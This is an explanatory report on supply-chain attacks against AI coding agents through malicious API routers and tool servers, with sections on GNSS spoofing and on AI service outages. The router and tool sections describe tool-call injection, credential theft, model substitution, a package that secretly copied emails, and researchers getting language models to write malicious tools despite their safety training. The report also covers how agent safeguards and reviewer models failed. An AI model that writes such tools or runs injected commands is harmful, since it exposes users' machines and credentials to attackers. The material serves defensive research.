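Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call it returned, and looked for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also exposed AWS credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to the routers' operators, then watched for anyone using them.

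| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected malicious code, and the true share may be higher. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only certain programming projects, and only when the agent was running commands without asking its user. A short test would have missed both. The audit also couldn't detect operators who had copied credentials but not yet used them.

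The figure doesn't apply to all routers, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it excluded routers that companies run for their own staff. The figure also doesn't show whether paying makes a router safer, since one case in 28 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

An honest operator may also unknowingly pass traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other people soon began sending customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran every tool call without asking for approval, so an attacker in the researchers' place could have run commands on the users' machines.

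### What manipulation does to a coding agent

The audit counted bad routers but didn't examine their effects on the agents that use them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports July 2026 tests of those effects on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers recorded a model's genuine responses while an agent fixed a real software bug, then replayed the recording through their own router. They altered one response per run so that any change in the agent's behavior came from that alteration.

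The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, writing faulty code, leaking private data and installing compromised software. They tried each on three bugs. In the crudest version, the router replaced the model's response with the harmful call. In subtler versions, it put the harmful call next to the genuine ones, or also rewrote the model's explanation to match.

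None of the agents blocked any of the harmful calls, even under stricter settings. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to prevent changes, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a tool call the model never wrote. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router. The researchers left out settings in which a person approves each action, so the result doesn't show what an attentive user would have caught.

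Users would probably not have noticed the manipulation from the results. In the crudest version, the share of bugs that Claude Code fixed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model behind it. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues added a security weakness to correct bug fixes, 69% of the altered programs passed their public tests but failed a hidden security test.

Fu and colleagues then tried two more defenses on Claude Code. One allowed only approved websites and software packages. The other had a separate model review each action over a direct connection that bypassed the router. The ranges in the table cover the four versions of the attack.

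| Defense | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi 2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The review step never inspected edits to existing files. These edits made up 49 of the 400 harmful calls, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed about 12% of the harmful calls.

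Approved lists did much better in the earlier audit, where, according to Crosley, a list blocked every simulated attack and only 1% of harmless commands. But those attacks all fetched something from an unapproved source, while many attacks in the later experiment, such as faulty code, fetched nothing. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the list, every attack got past it.

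These percentages apply only when the router is hostile, so they don't show how often agents are attacked. An agent using a router picked at random from the audit would have about a 2% chance of getting one that injects code, and its own safeguards would then be unlikely to help. An agent connected directly to its provider doesn't face this risk.

### Is it the advertised model?

A reseller can also cheat without tampering with tool calls, by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the provider doesn't sell, and don't document where they send requests. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

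Researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services. Their fingerprinting method sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 matched the wrong model. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In a trial where the researchers knew which models they were testing, the method wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model was genuine. At that rate, fewer than one false match would be expected among the 24 combinations.

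Not all the mismatches look like fraud. In 4 of the 11, the match was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. These may be errors in the test or carelessness by the reseller.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee quality either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they correctly answered about 37% of questions on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why.

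Substitution is harder to detect if the seller swaps only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs their own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer from the service is, meaning how low a probability the model gives to the words in it. Each answer then gets a score:

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

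Honest services also sometimes produce unusual answers because they use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more than different settings would explain.

For each of the 26 honest services, the test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 cases. In one case it had no chance, because an older Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings, was too similar to the newer one. Two earlier tests detected nothing when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The new test requires the model's weights,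 so customers of closed models can't use it.

Demand for shadow services comes partly from providers' own restrictions. OpenAI, for example, doesn't sell direct access in China, Russia or Iran. Such restrictions can push users toward services that are more likely to be manipulated or to close. By the time Zhang and colleagues published, 4 of the 17 services had shut down.

### A fault that a provider didn't notice

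A model's answers can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

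Because of a routing bug, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The bug affected some users much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic fixed it on 4 September, a month after it began, and finished dealing with the other bugs on 12 September. The company says it never lowers quality because of high demand.

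The company gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users' reports also conflicted, since most people saw nothing wrong.

The bug would have been even harder for a customer to detect early on, when it affected 0.8% of requests. A test of 200 requests would then have included one or two affected answers on average. For customers who bought the same model through Amazon, the bug affected at most 0.18% of requests. Regularly sending the same test questions through two sellers might therefore reveal a serious fault at one of them, though not a rare one.

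### Tool servers that turn malicious

A tool server's operator can falsify results, as a router's can, but a tool can also do harm while returning accurate results. In September 2025, the security company Koi found an example in postmark-mcp, a software package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that secretly copied every email to a server belonging to the package's developer. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own tool server on npm, the site that distributed the package.

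An agent using the package had no sign of trouble. When it called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it and returned an accurate confirmation. The checks on tool results described in the previous section would not have helped, because the results were correct. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but the copies already on users' computers kept working.

It isn't clear how many people this affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organizations were using the package, while Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one user can download a package many times.

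Koi has since reported finding 341 malicious "skills" (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent), according to a reference in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Such counts confirm that the problem exists outside laboratories. To estimate how likely a user is to install a malicious tool, researchers would also need to know how many tools were checked and how often people install each one.

Malicious tools are cheap to make. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 kinds of harmful behavior, such as stealing passwords, deleting files and slowing down the agent. The researchers got language models to write tools that did these things, despite the models' safety training, at an average cost of one to three cents per working tool. They produced 1,300 purely malicious tools and hid harmful code in copies of 5,727 real ones.

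Hu and colleagues ran these through existing detection software, including general malware scanners and products from Cisco and Tencent made for AI tools. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Because the researchers made every malicious tool themselves, the test doesn't show how many are in circulation. It also covers only tools whose code a scanner can read. If a tool runs on someone else's server, a user can't inspect the code or know when it changes.

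### Pinned versions

The simplest protection against malicious updates is to pin a version, which means installing one fixed release and refusing later ones until someone has checked them. Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 protected users from the malicious code in version 1.0.16, but anyone who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept that code.

Pinning also delays security fixes. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole users' credentials. LiteLLM is a popular router that companies run themselves. Teams that had pinned an older version avoided the theft, but any that kept that version through the autumn were exposed to another flaw, which Crosley describes. In every final release from before 9 August, anyone with an account on the router could make it send its provider keys to an address of their choice.

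Pinning works poorly for remote services. The user's software can record a tool's description and ask for approval again if the description changes, but the operator can change the code behind the tool without changing the description. Choosing a fixed version of a model has the same limit. Anthropic's bugs were in the systems that ran its models, so they affected customers who hadn't changed versions.

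### Signed responses

A provider could sign each response so that the agent can tell whether a router has changed it, much as DKIM does for email. Signing the whole response causes false alarms, because honest routers often reformat messages slightly. Luo and colleagues therefore have the provider sign only the parts that determine what the agent does, such as a tool's name and inputs. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. It expects every response to be signed, so a router can't avoid the check by removing the signature.

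In the paper's tests, the program rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added less than 0.02% to the response time. Signatures let an agent detect alterations that would otherwise go unnoticed. The router can still refuse to pass messages on, but the agent can respond by switching to another router or stopping.

The main obstacle to signing is that providers have to take part, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. A signature also doesn't stop a router from reading the traffic, so Luo and colleagues add encryption for the content. A provider could still secretly use a cheaper model and sign that model's answers.

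### Attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose a protection that doesn't need the provider's help. The part of the router that handles readable text runs in an enclave, a section of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect or change. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program is running. The user's software sends nothing until it has checked that this is the program it expects.

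This blocked all four kinds of router attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including credential theft. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, compared with around a second for the model to answer.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't prove that the program is harmless, so someone still has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the critical part to 851 lines for this reason. When they planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

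The design requires users to trust the maker of the hardware and the cloud company that runs it, instead of the router's operator. That may be better for someone who would otherwise use an unknown reseller, but it doesn't reduce the leverage of a government with authority over the cloud company. Operators also have to agree to use the design, and dishonest ones won't, so users would have to refuse routers without it.

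### Least privilege and confirmation

The remaining defenses limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) applies this principle to passwords and keys. The model never receives them, so a router between the agent and the model cannot steal them. A separate component adds the right key to a request just before it goes to the service.

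The paper scores threats from 1 to 25, based on the researchers' judgment. Its method lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a tool with too much access only from 20 to 15. Narrowing a tool's access isn't always enough. An email tool has to send email, and postmark-mcp needed no other access to copy its users' messages. Limiting which servers it could contact wouldn't have stopped the copying, because the copies went out through Postmark like any other email. A rule in the mail service that blocked unknown recipients could have stopped it.

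An agent can also ask its user to confirm irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions. This would have given the users in the 401 unattended Codex sessions a chance to stop a harmful command. People are more likely to read these requests if the agent asks only about irreversible actions, since someone who has to approve every file it opens will soon approve everything without reading.

But users can judge only what they are shown. A router can rewrite the explanation that accompanies a harmful command, and postmark-mcp added its hidden recipient after any user approval. Confirmation of a large payment should therefore come from the service that will carry it out, over a separate connection. If a bank's own app shows the amount and the recipient's account number, a router that has altered the agent's instructions can't change what the app displays.

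## Trials and measurements: satellite positioning under jamming and spoofing

States were interfering with satellite positioning long before anyone resold access to language models. Researchers can also measure this interference far better than dishonest routers, because most airliners continually broadcast estimates of how accurate their position data is.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time at which it sent the signal. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. But the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 meters. So for each satellite:

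measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. The solution gives it the exact time as well as its position, and many communications networks use that time to stay synchronized.

GPS signals are weak when they reach a receiver because the satellites orbit at about 20,000 km. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 km from a receiver needs only a millionth of a satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong. *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* (Cockfield, 2026) describes a test satellite in low orbit, built by the company Xona, whose signals are about 100 times stronger. A given jammer could therefore block them from only a tenth as far away as it could block GPS signals.

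Jamming usually causes an obvious failure because the receiver stops reporting a position, whereas a spoofed receiver can keep reporting a false one without any sign of a fault. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews may not notice it at once and sometimes get no cockpit warning. A machine that relies on the false position will also act on it. If false signals place a hovering drone ten meters east of its true position, it will fly ten meters west to correct the error, and its log will record no movement.

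The error can spread to other systems. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a July 2025 paper from the United Nations aviation agency, warns that a false position can set off false ground-proximity alarms and a false time can break the data link between an aircraft and its controllers. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, reports effects on systems that nobody had recognized as using satellite signals.

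### What states can do

The United States, the European Union, Russia and China each run one of the four global satellite positioning systems, and any of them could degrade its own signal. The United States did so for most of the 1990s under a policy called Selective Availability, which gave civilian GPS users errors of up to about 100 meters. Military receivers could remove the error. The government suspended the policy during the 1991 Gulf War, when many of its own soldiers were using civilian receivers. Later in the decade, the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that canceled most of the error for ships.

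President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, in May 2000, and in 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't have the feature. When he ended it, Clinton said the United States could instead deny GPS to a particular region. Being able to choose the target makes it easier for a state to use the chokepoint effect, in which it cuts off others' access to a service it controls.

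A state can deny satellite positioning with transmitters near the people it wants to affect, even if it has no satellites of its own. IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation. The ICAO Council has objected to interference from North Korea since 2012. In June 2025, the Council gave Russia 30 days to stop, and according to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, Russia didn't reply. In October 2025, the ICAO Assembly found that interference from both countries violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Russia denies the charge. The Assembly's resolutions condemned both states but didn't impose a penalty.

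### Defenses, one layer at a time

The first defense is a consistency check among satellites. With exactly four satellites, the receiver always finds a solution, even if one of the distances is wrong. A fifth gives it one more equation than it has unknowns, so a single bad distance usually leaves a mismatch. The receiver can then detect the error but not identify the faulty satellite. With six, it can find the faulty one by leaving out each satellite in turn, because only the group without the faulty satellite will be consistent.

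This check was designed to detect broken satellites. It works poorly against a spoofer who imitates the whole set of satellites, because the false signals all come from one source and agree with each other.

Authentication deals with part of this problem. Galileo now adds a digital signature to its navigation messages, which lets a receiver confirm that the content came from Galileo. The receiver computes distance from the signal's arrival time, which the signature doesn't cover, so spoofing is harder but still possible. Aviation will benefit later, since ICAO expects its standards for Galileo authentication to apply from 2029.

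Using several constellations protects against a fault in one of them or a decision by the state that runs it. It helps less against jamming because the systems broadcast in the same or neighboring frequency bands, and IATA cautions that broadband interference can cover all of them. ICAO expects airliners to start using receivers that support two frequencies and several constellations between 2032 and 2035. Todd Humphreys, who leads the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, attributes the delay to slow certification. In the laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), he says aviation receivers use technology more than a decade old.

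The remaining defenses don't need satellites at all. An inertial system measures acceleration and rotation, and adds up the movements since its last known position. Nobody can jam it from outside, but its errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *a*, the position error after time *t* is:

error = ½*at*²

With an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the estimated position is off by 18 meters after one minute and 1,800 meters after ten. With the same error, a car that needs its position to within a meter has about 14 seconds before the estimate exceeds that limit, and a drone with 20 meters of clearance has about 63 seconds. A car can slow the drift by counting the turns of its wheels. Airliners carry much better instruments, which typically drift by a kilometer or two in an hour.

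Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can correct the drift by matching what they detect against a stored map. This matching works poorly over open water, in fog, or where snow covers the landmarks. ICAO is also studying star tracking, terrain matching and navigation by small variations in the Earth's magnetic field.

Most automated vehicles combine several of these sources into one estimate, a technique called sensor fusion. Fusion can also spread errors between sources. If a vehicle keeps using its satellite position to correct its inertial system, a false position will gradually corrupt that backup as well. ICAO therefore wants future aircraft systems designed so that no sensor can corrupt another, and expects that work to take until 2030.

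### Trials on drones, ships and cars

In one of the best-known trials, in June 2012, Humphreys's group spoofed a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The false signals made the drone compute that it was climbing, so it descended to compensate. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

A year later, the group tested a 65-meter yacht in the Mediterranean with its crew's cooperation. False signals made the yacht appear to drift off course, so the crew corrected the heading. After several corrections, the chart showed the yacht on its planned line while it was on a parallel track hundreds of meters away. No alarm went off. People were on the bridge throughout, but they and the autopilot relied on the same false position.

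Both vehicles relied heavily on GPS. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested whether sensor fusion would protect a driverless car from spoofing. They added simulated spoofing to recordings of six real drives and ran them through the positioning software of a production-grade system that combined GPS, inertial sensors and lidar. In every recording, at least 97% of attempts to push the car off the road succeeded, as did at least 91.3% of attempts to put it in the wrong lane. When the other sensors' estimates were uncertain, the false satellite position dominated the combined estimate. The software could then reject the correct lidar readings as outliers.

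Fusion therefore didn't work like a vote among independent sources. In a 2023 follow-up, Shen and colleagues kept a lane-marking camera separate and compared its readings with the fused position. On recorded drives, the check detected every attack without a false alarm, then stopped the car in its lane. The method depends on visible lane markings, and about six recordings are too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms over millions of miles.

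Newer trials have concentrated on navigating without satellites. Muradoglu and colleagues (2025), who work for the sensor company Q-CTRL, flew magnetometers over Australia and matched the readings to maps of the Earth's magnetic field. On every flight, their position error was at least 11 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system, and their lowest error was 22 meters. In a road vehicle, the improvement was sevenfold. An error of 22 meters is small enough to keep an aircraft clear of a mountain but too large to keep a car in its lane. Nobody tried to mislead the sensors during the trials.

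Every year since 2022, Norwegian authorities have run Jammertest, an open trial on the island of Andøya where companies can expose receivers, drones and vehicles to real jamming and spoofing. Participants mostly decide for themselves what to publish, so failures are probably less likely to become public than successes.

### How much interference there is

IATA's flight data show 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021 and roughly twice as many by 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is only slightly higher. The data come from aircraft recordings, so they don't depend on pilots filing reports. But they count only losses of signal, so they can miss spoofing, which doesn't always cause one. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

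Incident reports of jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and those of spoofing rose 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. However, the number of reports depends on reporting rules and habits. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) tells airlines that they needn't report jamming that had no effect on safety, but should report every case of spoofing. Such guidance may partly explain why spoofing reports grew faster.

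EASA also infers interference from aircraft broadcasts. Each aircraft transmits a score from 0 to 11 for the reliability of its position, where 11 means within 7.5 meters and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA looks for regions where several aircraft that previously had good scores drop below about 7. To find spoofing, it looks for aircraft that seem to have moved impossibly fast. This method would miss a false position that changes slowly.

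| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA flight data | Recorded signal losses per 1,000 flights | 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| IATA incident reports | Incidents that airlines report | Jamming up 67% and spoofing up 193% from 2023 to 2025 |
| EASA broadcast analysis | Regions where many aircraft have poor position data | 43 regions in the week to 25 November 2026, 6 with signs of spoofing |

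Averages understate interference in the worst-affected regions. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report to ICAO in which Sweden and five neighboring countries traced interference to Kaliningrad and three other places in Russia. The interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, and more than 27% of the region's flights in April. Interference has also reached places far from any war. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase since September 2025 in Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

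The best total for spoofing alone is very rough. *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), from RNTF, a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, cites EASA's count of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing. It also quotes a belief that real events are 50 times more common than reported ones, which would mean about 300,000 a year, but the multiplier is a guess.

### The New Mexico crash

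Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso, New Mexico, hit a mountain, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) linked the crash to a military jamming exercise at White Sands. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US agency that investigates accidents, confirms that the military was jamming GPS in the area and gives this timeline:

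| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The plane takes off |
| 00:00 | The crew reports losing GPS and asks for a heading |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07 | The plane's position broadcasts return to normal |
| 00:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears it to approach visually |
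| 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume, and gaps in the broadcasts return |
| 00:15 | The plane hits the mountain |

The NTSB hasn't determined the cause of the crash and expects to finish its investigation in 2027. There was no moon, and the Capitan Mountains stood between the plane and the airport. Experts quoted in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) thought the pilots should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or flying visually.

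The crew's briefing included a notice that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles of the test site at 10,000 feet, between 21:00 and 00:29 local time. That circle is larger than mainland France. Such a notice is accurate, but it gives a crew little idea of whether they will lose the signal on a particular flight. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Military GPS Interference Disrupts Airline Flights* (2021), Humphreys said of earlier military tests that people are bad at staying alert for the rare failure of something that nearly always works. After reporting the loss of GPS, the crew first asked for the landing procedure that depends on it, and only later for the ground-based one.

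The ground-based fallback may also have been unavailable, because the weather station at Ruidoso was out of service. The published instructions prohibited both instrument approaches without a local air-pressure setting, so the crew may have had no authorized instrument approach even if GPS had been working. Checking a fallback on the day can reveal problems like this that are unrelated to the emergency.

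Live information might have been more useful than the notice. The plane's broadcasts took over six minutes to recover after the controller's request, and the NTSB's timeline includes no message telling the crew that the jamming was about to resume. The supervisor had let it resume because the plane was on a visual approach and didn't seem to need GPS. But terrain warnings can also rely on satellite positioning, and they matter most when a crew can't see the ground. Investigators haven't yet established whether the plane lost any.

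Better equipment might also have helped. A separate tracking device on the same plane recorded satellite positions for the whole flight, including during gaps in the broadcasts. The NTSB hasn't explained the difference, but it fits Humphreys's complaint about old certified receivers.

Humphreys thinks the plane probably flew into "cover jamming". The Army surrounds spoofing tests at White Sands with powerful jammers so that the false signals don't mislead civilian aircraft. If so, the Army deliberately replaced a silent failure with an explicit one. That is usually the right choice, but it is safe only if everyone affected can manage without the service.

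An automated aircraft would need interference warnings in a form that software can use. ICAO cites a count of 18 different codes for interference notices worldwide, which makes it impossible to filter the notices reliably. It is introducing two standard codes, one for interference and one for spoofing.

### What a machine should do as confidence falls

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin issued after the crash, warns that interference can also disable a drone's geofencing (which keeps it inside permitted airspace), obstacle avoidance and automatic return to base. Many drones return to base when they lose their radio link, but they usually need satellite positioning to find the way. A jammer that blocks both the radio link and the satellite signals therefore disables the main service and its fallback together.

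Advice to airline crews offers a starting point for machines. EASA and IATA tell them to check their position against sources that don't use satellites, inform air traffic control and switch to other means of navigation. For a delivery drone, this could become a set of stages:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Satellites, inertial sensors and camera agree | Fly normally |
| Satellite signal lost, other sources agree | Continue only while the possible drift is smaller than the clearance, and inform the operator |
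| Sources disagree | Stop using the satellite position, slow down, move away from people and other aircraft, and inform the operator |
| No source can confirm the position | Land where the camera shows clear ground |

In the third stage, the drone shouldn't average the positions, because that would still leave half the error. It also shouldn't rely on the receiver's own accuracy score, which can be high even when the position is false.

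The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on how common interference is in the region. Suppose a check detects 90% of interference and wrongly flags 1% of clean flights. If 27% of flights in a region meet interference, 97% of alarms are real, but if only one flight in 1,000 does, 8% of alarms are real. A machine can therefore use interference maps to decide how quickly to stop relying on the satellite position.

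After interference, the system should also wait before relying on the satellite signal again. In IATA's data from about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A sensible rule would be to accept the satellite position only after it has agreed with the other sources for several minutes.

A car has less time to respond than a drone, but it usually has better references because its cameras and lidar can detect the road. It can use them to keep its lane while it looks for a place to stop. If the disagreement begins in a tunnel or at a junction, driving on slowly may be safer than stopping at once.

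Little is known about how well AI-driven machines cope with jamming and spoofing in service. The large datasets come from airliners, whose crews can ask a controller for help and notice problems that software may miss. There seems to be no comparable public data for delivery drones or robotaxis. To provide it, operators would have to publish how many hours their vehicles spent under interference, how often the software detected it, how long detection took, and how far the vehicle had strayed by then. Regulators may not be asking for this yet. RNTF noted in October 2026 that automated traffic management for drones can't work without good position data, and that, as it understands them, US drone rules barely mention the subject.

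## Case reports: outages at clouds and model providers

Model providers and cloud companies post a notice when a service fails and sometimes follow it with a postmortem explaining what went wrong and why. They publish much more than drone and robotaxi operators, who disclose little about how their machines cope with lost services. The notices and postmortems cover the failures most likely to stop a software agent, although the companies choose what to include.

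### Three assistants down in one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within 80 minutes of one another. The table combines times, converted to UTC, from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

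| Service | Start | End | Products that failed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Website, API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | Website, mobile apps, API, Grok on X | An outage at its computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 | Several ChatGPT and Codex products | A routing error |

The end time given for ChatGPT is when OpenAI put a fix in place. The company recorded more errors afterward, and Pulsetic's copy of its status log, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows that it didn't close the incident until 16:55. Some people who supervised Codex from their phones then had to pair the devices again, so an agent may not reconnect to its user automatically after an outage.

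The Claude outage was partial. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's list of affected models, which includes Mythos, Fable and Opus models but not the cheaper Sonnet 5. An application that could switch to Sonnet 5 could presumably have kept working without changing providers, although Sonnet 5 had its own 19-minute fault earlier that day.

The failure also affected companies that build on Claude. According to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026), the coding program Cursor reported failed agent turns from 14:17 to 16:31 and blamed Anthropic. Cursor posted its notice 51 minutes after Anthropic's, so a customer who watched only Cursor's status page would have learned the cause late.

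### Was there a shared cause?

Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. They went down seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for the outage in Memphis. ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the computing power at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center there. But Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and it hasn't named a supplier in connection with this outage. It was more specific about a different fault on 28 August, which it attributed to an "upstream cloud provider".

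ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two. It began 73 minutes after Grok's, and OpenAI didn't mention a supplier in its explanation. No company has confirmed a cause common to all three.

Early reports blamed Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi, citing the website 9to5Google, wrote that a suspected Azure fault appeared to have caused the outages. Its evidence was that all three companies used Azure and had failed at about the same time. Pingoru's *Microsoft Azure Outage History* (2026) lists a network problem in Azure's East US region that day, which may have encouraged the theory. But that problem lasted from 10:03 to 10:36, and Claude's main outage began almost three hours later. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) contains no review of an incident on 3 September. Azure could still have played a part that Microsoft hasn't disclosed, but nobody has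 published evidence that it did.

### Did users overload the remaining services?

Some people on X suggested that Grok and Claude users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is possible in principle. Magerramov's neighbors slowed down the mobile network in a similar way when their home internet failed. The timing also fits, since ChatGPT failed last.

The direct evidence that users leaving one service overloaded another is weak. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can cause an overload without any extra users. On 14 July, according to OpenAI, a routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and made ChatGPT's website unavailable for about 40 minutes. Claude users did see errors labelled "529 Overloaded", according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), but a service can also become overloaded when it loses servers. Claude's outage began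 before Grok's, so users leaving Grok can't have started it.

Google's Gemini was the obvious alternative when ChatGPT and Claude failed. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, received about 500 about Gemini and more than 35,000 about ChatGPT. Google did not confirm an outage. If many users did switch to Gemini, it apparently handled the load. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* claims that rivals saw more activity during another ChatGPT outage, but gives no figures. Minute-by-minute request counts from each provider would show whether users switched, but only the providers have them.

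### How well a backup would have worked

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes. If ChatGPT's outage ended with the 15:17 fix, the overlap was only 34 minutes. The difference matters to anyone who had arranged a backup for Claude, which was down for 173 minutes:

| Backup for Claude | Share of Claude's outage when the backup was working |
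|---|---|
| Grok | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 46–80% |
| Gemini | Probably all of it |

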